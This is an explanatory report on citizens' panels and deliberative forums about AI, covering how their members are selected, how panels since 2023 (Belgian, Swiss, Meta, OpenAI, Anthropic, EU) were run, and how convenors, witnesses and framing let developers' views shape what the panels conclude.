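# Citizens' panels on artificial intelligence and their dependence on industry expertise

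## What the panels are and what only the companies know

A citizens' panel on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of ordinary people who learn about AI, discuss it with one another and report what they think should happen. Organisers choose the members by lot, so that the group resembles the population it comes from. The general term for such a group, on any subject, is "mini-public". *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) counts citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries, consensus conferences and deliberative polls as mini-publics. The names suggest different sizes and durations, but "citizens' panel" can refer to any of them when the subject is AI.

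Mini-publics are older than the debate about AI. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended repealing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the repeal in a 2018 referendum. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper that proposes mini-publics for decisions about data, lists Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen among the cities that have made them a permanent part of government. Since 2023, governments, institutes and companies have also held mini-publics on AI.

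Developers, the organisations that build AI models, hold much of the information about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most developers are companies, though some are universities, and they stand to gain or lose from government decisions. A panel that has to learn from them may adopt their view, a difficulty that did not arise with abortion.

### From invitation letter to final report

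Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry used the occasion to convene a panel on AI. The convenor is the body that commissions a panel, pays for it and receives its report. The Belgian Presidency's final report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), gives detailed recruitment figures.

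The organisers started from a commercial database of three million of the country's nearly 12 million residents, which left many people with no chance of an invitation. They drew 16,200 names at random, in proportion to the population of each region, and sent each person a letter in January 2024. Poorer people volunteer for panels much less often than others, so half the letters went to people in less favourable circumstances. A third went to people aged 16 to 24, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time.

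In reply, 1,170 people volunteered, a response rate of 7.22 per cent. (The website of FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry in question, gives 1,070, but only the higher number fits that rate.) A second draw then selected 60 of them, using targets the organisers had set for language, region, age, sex, socio-economic position, origin and the right to vote in European elections.

Selection by lot, with or without such targets, is called sortition. Ideally, everyone has the same chance of a seat, which is *k*/*N* for a panel of *k* seats and a population of *N*. Real panels cannot work like this because more than nine in ten people do not accept the invitation, and those who accept differ from those who do not. Organisers therefore set quotas and use an algorithm to fill them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes how the algorithm assigns a probability to each possible panel that meets the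 quotas, and a draw then decides which panel sits. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them, so organisers can calculate it and keep the chances as even as the quotas allow.

A panel in French-speaking Switzerland shows how far the second draw can correct imbalances among volunteers. A research centre at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, convened it in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 7,000 letters brought 734 answers to a questionnaire, and 177 of the respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. Graduates made up 44.0 per cent of respondents and 49.2 per cent of these volunteers, but 37.5 per cent of the 40 panel members. People who placed themselves on the political right fell from 11.2 per cent of respondents to 6.8 per cent of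 volunteers, and rose only to 8.1 per cent of the panel, or three people. Neither the Swiss nor the Belgian targets included volunteers' existing views of AI, so a panel could match the census well and still contain too many enthusiasts or too many worriers.

The Belgian members met for three weekends between February and April 2024. Each received 320 euros for the full six days, plus meals, childcare and, for those who lived far from Brussels, a hotel room. All 60 came at the start and three dropped out later. On the first weekend they tried out 15 applications of AI, wrote down questions and heard experts answer them. On the second they split into groups by subjects they had picked themselves, such as work, health, defence and the climate, and sorted the effects they wanted from those they did not. Speakers from universities, business and government responded to their work. On the third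 weekend more experts commented on the draft, and the members then went through it message by message and voted. A separate oversight committee, which supervised the panel's design and fairness, met four times.

The panel adopted a text of nine key messages, with only a few abstentions and votes against. Such near-agreement is usual in mini-publics, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*. On 25 May 2024 the members presented the text to Belgian and European politicians. FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes the prime minister's friendly but noncommittal reply that the results could feed into EU policy.

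Other convenors use different procedures. The European Commission brings together about 150 people from all 27 member states for each panel, which meets for three sessions, the first for ideas, the second for drafts and the third for final recommendations. Its contractors recruit mostly by telephone. The Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023) reports that an average of 4.46 per cent of the people approached agreed to join its panel on virtual worlds, the immersive online environments that users enter through a headset or a screen.

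Meta uses deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups and then answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab publishes the results, and Meta says it takes them to its teams to inform decisions about products and policy. Participants choose among proposals that somebody else has written rather than drafting a joint text, so the organisers' wording has more weight than it does on a panel like the Belgian one.

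### The panels since 2023

The panels have covered a wide range of subjects, and most have dealt more with uses of AI than with frontier AI. The People's Panel on AI in England came closest to dealing with frontier AI, because it ran alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) announced 12 members; 11 took part, according to JRF's *Let's give people power over AI*. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists a global governing body for AI as the first of the panel's recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) covered a jury on AI in healthcare organised by IPPOSI, a patients' platform in Ireland.

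Meta's forums are far larger. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a forum in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed chatbots. A year later, Meta held a second forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). *Community Forums*, a copy of Meta's own list, gives the attendance as 887.

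| Date | Subject and place | Members | Convenor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2023 | Virtual worlds; 27 EU countries | 140 | European Commission | 23 recommendations |
| Oct 2023 | Chatbots; Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Meta, with Stanford | Survey results before and after discussion |
| Nov 2023 | People's Panel on AI; England | 11 | Connected by Data | Recommendations to government, industry and others |
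| Feb–Apr 2024 | AI in the EU; Belgium | 60 | Belgian foreign ministry | Nine key messages |
| Sep–Dec 2024 | AI in healthcare; Ireland | 24 | IPPOSI | 25 recommendations |
| Oct 2024 | AI agents; India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Meta, with Stanford | Survey results before and after discussion |
| Nov 2025 | AI in society; French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 20 proposals |
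| Ended Nov 2026 | Democratic resilience, including AI; 27 EU countries | About 150 | European Commission | 23 recommendations |

The member count for the virtual worlds panel is the number of people who attended at least one session, out of 150 invited. The European Commission's *Citizens' panel report on virtual worlds* (2023) includes the panel's 23 recommendations as an annex. The panel on democratic resilience also produced 23 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, but AI was one of many topics there. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) lists "information and technology" as one of the four areas those recommendations cover. Meta also held a forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses in November 2025, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy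 Lab (2026) has reported on it.

More panels may follow. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal from the same month for a standing British assembly.

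### What the lottery does not protect

Panels appeal partly because industry has little hold over their members. A member of parliament has an election to win, may need donors for the next campaign, and may hope for a job in the industry afterwards. Panel members sit for a few days and go home, so they have no such interests to protect. Companies also can't court them in advance, because nobody knows who they are until the draw. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a global assembly with this kind of independence, one that represents humanity's diversity and answers neither to the frontier companies nor to national governments.

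The protection has small gaps. The Belgian organisers barred holders of political office, employees of political parties, serving diplomats and anyone involved in running the panel. They did not list employees of technology companies, though one or two such members on a panel of 60 would have little influence.

A larger gap is in what members are told. Members with nothing to gain still have to learn from someone what an AI system can do, how often it fails and what its successor will be like. They are worse placed to learn this than politicians. A parliamentary committee has staff and years to work in, and it can call a speaker back when the account changes. The Belgian panel had six days and the Swiss panel four, and many of the Belgians were new to the subject. A company that cannot donate to members can still speak to them or supply a figure that someone else quotes.

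Some of the Belgian members saw this themselves. They wrote that power and knowledge about AI lie with a few mostly non-European companies, naming OpenAI, and asked for governments to have access to experts who know as much as industry's experts. When the panel voted on its message about the economy, one member doubted that the message belonged in the text yet, and another added that the panel did not know enough to treat it as a separate item.

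Distrust of companies only partly protects a panel from their influence. In the survey that preceded the Swiss panel, 10 per cent of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57 per cent for universities and research institutes. A panel with similar views will probably discount what a company's representative tells it, but it has much less reason to discount the same claim from a professor who read it in the company's publication.

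### Information asymmetry

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side knows much more than the other about the matter to be decided. The usual example is the sale of a used car, where only the seller knows the car's faults. The buyer can take the car to a mechanic, but someone who wants to inspect an unreleased AI model normally needs the developer's permission, and often the developer's equipment too.

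Developers know, and outsiders mostly do not:

- what their unreleased models can do. Staff at the leading companies work with models that the public cannot yet use, so a panel that tries out "the latest AI" is trying out something older
- how their models performed on internal tests, including tests whose results the company decided not to publish
- what text, images and other material went into training. The Belgian members wanted the EU to be able to verify these datasets
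- which incidents have occurred, from misuse by customers to actions by a model that nobody intended, where neither the press nor a regulator has heard of them
- what they plan to build next, how soon, and what result would make them stop.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for withholding such information. Competitors would benefit from details of training, and a full account of how a model helped a tester plan an attack could help an attacker. Developers also do not know some things about their own models. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding an answer or does not have one.

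Developers' advantage in knowledge is much smaller for some questions than for others. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and researchers do. A panel on AI in hospitals can hear from doctors and patients, and a panel on deepfakes can hear from election officials and victims, all of whom know things that developers do not. The Belgian organisers deliberately left the technical workings of AI out of the discussions because they saw citizens' expertise as social and human. This made their panel less dependent on the people who build the systems, but it also left the panel poorly placed to judge claims about what the systems could do. A panel on the dangers of the next generation of models could not avoid such claims, and developers' advantage is greatest on that subject.

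### Three routes for developer framing

A developer framing is a way of presenting AI that suits those who build it, for example as inevitable or as a race that somebody has to win. Both ideas appear in the Belgian text. In one member's poem, the genie is out of the bottle, and the section on Europe's place in the world calls for more AI development to compete with other major powers. Neither passage proves that industry steered the panel, since ministers and newspapers use the same language. A framing can reach a panel through its remit, its witnesses or the facts available to it.

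The remit is the question or task that the convenor sets. At its October 2024 forum, Meta asked, "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Participants could argue about how agents should do this, but whether they should do it at all was outside the question.

Witnesses are the people who inform the panel, whether the programme calls them experts, speakers or resource persons. Company staff may belong among them because they know the product. A problem arises when only company staff, or people who share their outlook, explain what is possible. Witnesses can also inform a panel without giving talks. For example, members of the panel on virtual worlds got to know the technology at an exhibition where the computer maker Lenovo had a stand.

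The available facts limit a panel even when its remit is open and no company sends a speaker. An independent academic who describes the newest models will often rely on test results that the developer selected and published, and may have no others. This can happen without anyone in the room being biased, and members may not notice it. A convenor can rewrite a remit or add a witness on its own authority, but to get facts that a company has not released, it needs the company's consent, a regulator with the power to demand them, or an insider willing to talk.

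## Choosing who convenes and pays

The convenor sets the panel's remit, hires the people who choose the witnesses and pays for the briefing material. Who convenes a panel therefore affects every route by which developers' framing of the issues can reach it. Developers, governments, universities and charities have all convened panels on AI, and all have something at stake.

| Convenor | What it controls | What interest it has | How it can act on the result |
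|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The questions, the budget and unpublished facts about its models | Sales, reputation and light regulation | Change its models and its rules for them |
| Government | The remit, the budget and the timetable for any law | Public support for its policy, and investment by AI companies | Legislate, regulate or spend |
| University or charity | The method, the speakers and the briefing text | Grants, reputation and sometimes AI projects of its own | Publish, and try to persuade others |

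Convenors often work in partnership, which makes it harder to see who decided what.

### Public input at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 three developers tested ways of asking the public how AI should behave. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google as another company that has commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, the idea that public decisions should come from informed discussion.

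Meta's forum on chatbots, in October 2023, came closest to a citizens' panel. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The polling firm YouGov recruited the 1,545 participants from its pool of registered survey respondents. It also recruited a control group of 1,108 people, who answered the questions but did not join the discussions. Meta picked the four countries, all of which have many Meta users.

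Over one weekend the participants met by video in small groups, asked experts questions and considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab does not identify who drafted the material or the proposals in its account of the design. This matters because reviewers can correct a text but seldom change its subject. The lab groups the results under 12 questions, such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether they should use past conversations. None of the 12 covers what the law should require of companies that offer chatbots.

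The discussions changed some views, sometimes in ways that would not suit a company with a lot of user data. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points in Brazil and by about half a point in Spain and the United States, relative to the control group. In all three countries, support rose for letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history. Across the four countries, 30 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce seven or eight. Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain.

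Before the results came out, a Meta executive told the news site Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real". Evidence that Meta has used it is hard to find. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes what participants in the company's next forum wanted but names no product or rule that Meta changed as a result. It concludes that the public in the five countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", and connects this with the "personal superintelligence" that Meta expects to build. The forum had asked how agents should provide personalised experiences, so some support for personalisation was likely from the start.

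OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with public input on AI, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built tools for video discussion, public audits of AI models and turning people's values into training material. One team drew up guidelines for AI assistants with American participants. Democrats, Independents and Republicans each supported every guideline by more than 72 per cent, including those on vaccines. Opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so consulting the public once may not be enough. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

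OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. The team had two members in January 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*. In August 2025 the company published the results of another exercise in *Collective alignment*. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI and ranked four possible answers to every prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model instructed to apply the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers and another model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

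OpenAI announced changes to its rules, which Meta has not done in its summaries. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. When it launched the grants in 2023, OpenAI described a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides. In 2025, however, the participants ranked answers separately and the company made the decisions.

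Anthropic's experiment involved the technology more directly, because the company trained a model on the public's answers. Anthropic and its partner, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The experiment differed from a usual citizens' panel because a survey company supplied the participants and no witnesses informed them. Screening questions limited participation to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

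The organisers' choices shaped the outcome. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. It rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the rules could not give the model that ability. It also rejected a statement that would have kept AI from people with a criminal record. Participants could therefore influence how a chatbot answered, but not who should have access to it.

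To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B, and gave each statement *s* a score:

score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 99 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.495, so a statement that one group dislikes does badly even when most people support it. The organisers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, the document of principles used to train its models, and not on what they considered a sensible level of agreement. The constitution contained 95 ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

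Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's document and the company's shared about half their concepts and values. The public's document put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's document, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

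Anthropic later took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing it. She notes that Anthropic had already shown it could reach the public when it wanted to, since in 2025 its AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

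### Six companies and a university lab

In November 2025 Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in a joint forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from India and the United States. Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings, again without naming a change to any product.

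The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing material, and that some of them also answered participants' questions. It does not identify who drafted the material or who paid for the forum. One of the organisations that vetted the material was the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in 2023. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* states that the organisation had joined Stanford and the six companies in convening the public on agents, so one of the forum's partners helped vet its material.

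A month before the joint forum, the same lab organised a deliberation on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado attended. The lab asked them what the law should require, whereas in the forum with the companies it asked how people wanted agents to work. The companies' involvement is a likely reason for the difference, although two cases are too few to be sure.

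### Company money in research on panels

Developers also pay for research on how the public should deliberate. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that large technology companies funded many of the projects that use language models to support democratic decisions, and that some critics may dismiss such work as "democracy-washing". The paper sets aside motives and funding and judges the projects on their merits. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*, by contrast, argues that an AI company should not commission and fund a democratic process on regulating its own sector, any more than an oil company should.

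Funding from AI developers may bias findings, and it may also affect which subjects get studied, since researchers who need grants tend to work on problems that interest their funders. Selection by lot, or sortition, puts little lasting pressure on a company because the members meet for a weekend, give their advice and disperse. A trade union, a political party or an association of people harmed by a product can bargain for its members and return to the subject if the company ignores it. If developers fund research on sortition but little on these other bodies, sortition may come to look like the natural democratic answer to AI because so many researchers have had money to study it.

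This objection has limits. Sortition became established without help from AI companies, and academics who work with the companies still criticise them. Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme and now complains that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, defends the forums that her Stanford lab runs with Meta, arguing that company teams working alone have blind spots and face pressure to move fast. But she also writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for deliberation. Company money has probably influenced what researchers study more than what they conclude.

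Defenders of company forums reply that only the company can act on the answers, since a citizens' assembly cannot retrain a chatbot. Even the team behind Anthropic's experiment doubted that it could have trained its models without close help from the method's developers. Landemore similarly thinks that AI companies' reach makes them better placed than governments to consult the world quickly. ChatGPT, for example, had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In her plan, the companies would run a first consultation within months, and slower, publicly funded citizens' assemblies with official standing could later amend or replace the result.

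The argument that a company should convene a panel because only the company can act on the results is convincing for questions about how a particular model should behave. It does not apply when a panel discusses whether developers should need a licence, since a parliament would have to act on that. Even when only the company can act, someone else can choose the questions and pay the organisers. Anthropic, for example, could have trained its model on principles that an independent body had collected. A company's ability to act is therefore a good reason for it to take part in a panel and respond to it, but not a good reason to let it convene the panel.

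### Governments as convenors

A government can turn a panel's recommendations into law against a company's wishes. Stanger (2026) gives an example from Taiwan in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. In 2024, fraudsters were using deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos, to advertise false investments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited 447 people through a text-message lottery and asked them to deliberate online about what platforms should do. Support for requiring platforms to be transparent about their algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten supported a requirement to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required disclosure of deepfakes.

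A law that follows so quickly was probably in preparation when the participants met. They had a real decision to influence, unlike most members of company forums. But a ministry preparing a bill also has a reason to want public approval for it. Using a panel to give public approval to a policy already settled is called citizenwashing. A convenor can guard against this accusation by publishing a list of the decisions still open before the first session.

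Governments also have economic interests in AI. A minister who hopes to attract data centres or build up a national AI company may prefer a report that calls for investment to one that calls for limits. Developers can influence a government-run panel indirectly. If they have lobbied successfully for a policy, and officials write the panel's remit and briefing around it, the members may receive the developers' view without meeting anyone from the industry.

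### The Swiss panel and a university that builds AI

A university's recommendations carry weight because people trust it, but Stanger argues that universities cannot be independent governors of AI companies while they depend on those companies for computing power and research credits. She calls this a "conflict of position" and would rather give the task to civil society, with public libraries as a natural home. Work with industry can also affect the questions a university asks. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's invitation to a July 2026 symposium with industry leaders, lists topics that include trust in AI and strategies to overcome obstacles to adoption. Its title frames the subject around adoption rather than whether people are right to refuse some uses of AI.

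No company convened or funded the panel in French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center shared the cost with Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a Swiss foundation. Demoscan, an association that specialises in sortition, designed and ran the process. The members met at the EPFL AI Center over two weekends.

On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, introduced the subject. According to the centre, he covered the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, and "open models and Swiss initiatives". Two members of the Swiss parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. On the second day Salathé spoke again, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy association. Panel members then identified eight clusters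 of issues. They reduced these to five on the third day and wrote their proposals on the fourth.

The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. The members also asked for an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules. In another proposal, they asked for lasting public funding for AI research and development, citing EPFL, ETH Zurich, other universities and "the Apertus project" as examples.

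EPFL built the large language model Apertus with ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and they released it in September 2025, two months before the panel met. EPFL was therefore a developer as well as the home of the convenor, and one of the panel's proposals would bring money to its own project. In its final report, the EPFL AI Center describes itself as a producer of independent scientific knowledge and lists Salathé among the organisers, but does not mention EPFL's role in Apertus. It also does not mention an oversight committee like the one that supervised the Belgian panel.

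None of this proves that EPFL steered the members. People who spend four days at a leading technical institute may well think of it when they discuss research, and the proposal also names EPFL's competitors for funding. The survey before the panel did not report support for research funding separately, so nobody can tell how far opinion moved. Several other proposals, such as the audit body and the rights for authors, would make work harder for anyone who builds AI, including EPFL. Still, the mention of Apertus suggests that members had heard about it from a speaker or in the news, and the first day's programme included Swiss initiatives.

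A public developer has weaker motives than a company because it has no shareholders. EPFL and its partners also published Apertus with details of its training, so outsiders can check much of what they are told about the model. But a public developer still competes for grants and prestige, and it benefits from the idea that a country needs its own AI model. That idea is as much a developer's framing as the idea of a global race, and it is likely to be more persuasive coming from a professor than from a company. Members rated EPFL's neutrality highly in the exit survey, but they may not have known of its part in Apertus.

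The organisers could easily have fixed this by telling the members about EPFL's interest at the start and asking someone from an institution with no part in Apertus to give the introduction. They could also have invited a critic of public spending on national AI models. EPFL's researchers would still have been useful witnesses on how such models work.

### Checks on a convenor

Anyone setting up a panel should publish the following information before the first session, and anyone judging a finished panel should look for it.

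- Who paid for the panel, and what else do the organisers receive from developers? Research grants, free computing power and consultancy fees can matter as much as the panel's own budget. The EPFL AI Center names both funders of its panel, but a reader would also need to know about Apertus.
- What does the contract between the convenor and the organisers allow? It should show who can change the remit, reject a witness or delay the report. The organisers should have the right to publish the members' conclusions without the convenor's approval.
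- Who wrote the first draft of the briefing text, and who had the last word on it? A list of the people who vetted it answers neither question. Publishing the draft alongside their comments would show which objections the organisers accepted.
- Has the convenor promised to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for any refusal? The promise should also cover later changes of policy. Stanger describes how Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on content, and ultimately funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

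## Setting the question

If a government asks a panel how to build a new airport, members can argue about runways, noise and cost, but a member who wants no airport has nowhere to record that opinion. A facilitator who brings this member back to the task is only doing the job. By wording the remit this way, the government has settled the largest issue, whether to build at all, before any witness speaks, and choosing better witnesses will not reopen it.

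### How a frame works

Researchers call this framing. A frame is the set of terms in which people encounter an issue. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, describes it as consisting of a definition of the issue and the options, the category people put it in, the aspects that stand out, and the familiar symbols or metaphors that go with it. People then infer from the frame who is responsible and what the remedy is. Someone who thinks of AI as a race, for example, will tend to see delay as the problem and speed as the remedy. Barisione mentions a French panel on genetically modified crops that similarly tended to focus on national competition.

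A briefing can be framed without being one-sided. Organisers can give equal space to arguments for and against a proposal and still present all of them in the same terms. This can happen without the organisers intending it or the participants noticing.

Barisione's main example is a 2007 deliberative poll in which 367 people from 27 countries met in Brussels to discuss Europe's future, including its pensions. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent. The organisers' briefing set out four approaches to pensions, with arguments for and against each. But it began with the cost of an ageing population, and its "Facts" column listed only that the population was ageing and that the share of people of working age was shrinking. Of the 18 arguments, only the last four dealt with matters such as fairness, heavy physical work or the risk of poverty for people who invest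 badly. Participants could weigh every argument carefully and still think of pensions mainly as an expense.

Barisione does not claim that the frame caused the change of opinion. Good arguments for working longer may have persuaded the participants instead, and only an experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

Some researchers think panels can free themselves from frames. Calvert and Warren (2014) wrote a chapter on why frames are a problem and how mini-publics might overcome them. This hope has good grounds, since panel members have days to hear other views and ask why the organisers presented the issue as they did. Writers on the subject also distinguish framing meant to persuade, which favours one view, from framing meant for deliberation, which sets out several ways of seeing an issue so that people can compare them.

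Barisione agrees that deliberation can neutralise a frame, but only if participants also hear rival frames. In experiments, people become more tolerant when an issue is described in terms of free speech and more authoritarian when it is described in terms of public order. When they hear both descriptions, the effects seem to cancel out. A panel therefore needs rival frames as well as opposing arguments. "AI will destroy jobs" and "AI will create jobs" are opposing arguments, but both treat AI as a matter of employment. Asking who should own the machines that do most of the work is a different frame. Pellizzoni (2018) is more sceptical, arguing in *Framing (de)politicization in deliberative arenas* that mainstream theories of deliberation overlook how the power to frame an issue can take the politics out of it.

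### The European panel on virtual worlds

The European Commission had already announced an initiative on virtual worlds in its work programme for 2023, according to its report on the citizens' contribution. The department preparing that initiative helped write the panel's remit, together with the Commission's communication department and outside contractors. They asked members which vision, principles and actions should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds".

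Members could criticise undesirable or unfair virtual worlds, but the question gave them no opportunity to advise against developing any. Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three sessions, make this objection in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* and regard the panel as a case of citizenwashing.

A closed question is not always a fault. The questions that the European Commission lists for four other panels are all about how to do something or what to do. Hardly anyone wants more food waste, so a panel on that subject loses little if it cannot discuss whether to reduce it. But people could reasonably disagree about the goal for virtual worlds, and the companies selling the technology had an interest in one answer.

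Before the first session, members received an information kit, the European Commission's *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds* (2023). The Commission told them that many experts expected virtual worlds to be "the next Internet". It forecast that the market would grow from about €36 billion in 2021 to almost €900 billion by 2030, and that the wider sector could create up to 800,000 jobs in Europe by 2025. It listed the benefits first, beginning with trying on clothes online, and then warned about addiction, child abuse, deepfakes and the power of a few large companies. These warnings were serious, but the Commission presented them as the "pitfalls" of a technology that was coming.

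The first weekend began on 24 February 2023 in Brussels. The timetable in the European Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds Final Report* (2023) allowed 15 minutes to introduce the topic and then gave each member an hour at an exhibition. Petit and Oleart compare the exhibition to a trade show because creative agencies, IT consultancies and technology providers ran most of its nine stands. The exceptions included Belgium's fine arts museums and the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies technology and society. The next day, members made collages of the best and worst European virtual worlds they could imagine in 2050. Both tasks were based on the assumption that such worlds would exist.

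Members wrote down their questions on the Sunday morning. Experts answered some of them at the end of that day's plenary, while an improvisational theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions. By then the members had finished the visions on which they would later base their recommendations. Over the three sessions they sent in more than 150 written questions. Experts answered 30 in writing between the first and second sessions and dealt with the rest in meetings. Petit and Oleart report that one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse, the usual name for a network of virtual worlds, during the last round of work on the recommendations, when members were about to vote on how to govern it. The experts were not entirely to blame, since the Commission had admitted in the information kit that no agreed definition existed.

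The second session took place online in March, on a virtual-reality platform where each member controlled an avatar. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke about the company's "industrial metaverse", and the organisers played Renault's three-minute promotional video about it. According to Petit and Oleart, nobody told members to treat the video as advertising or offered a critical view of it. Members also chose the values that should guide virtual worlds. Citizens need experts least on questions of values, but the members still started from the EU's existing declaration on digital rights and principles.

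In April the members returned to Brussels, completed their 23 recommendations and rated each from 1 to 6. Petit and Oleart find that more than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development or the labour market. They also report that only Recommendation 13 mentions penalties for companies and only Recommendation 12 mentions binding legislation. Recommendation 13 called for penalties and rewards to make companies pay for their environmental costs, and Recommendation 12 called for laws requiring equipment that people can repair or recycle.

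Both counts are too low. In Recommendation 7, members wanted new regulations requiring companies to use a standard way of asking for consent to use personal data. In Recommendation 17, they asked for an EU legal act on the data that companies may collect. Recommendation 19, on when people may remain anonymous online, included sanctions for providers that break the rules. Members gave it an average of 5.4, the second-highest rating, behind teacher training. EU funding for developing virtual worlds received 4.8.

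The remit therefore did not stop members from wanting binding rules for companies, but it did limit what they said about whether the technology should go ahead. One of the panel's eight principles was that using virtual worlds should be a free choice, without disadvantages for people who stay out. Members defended an individual's right to refuse, but made no recommendation on whether the EU as a whole should refuse or wait.

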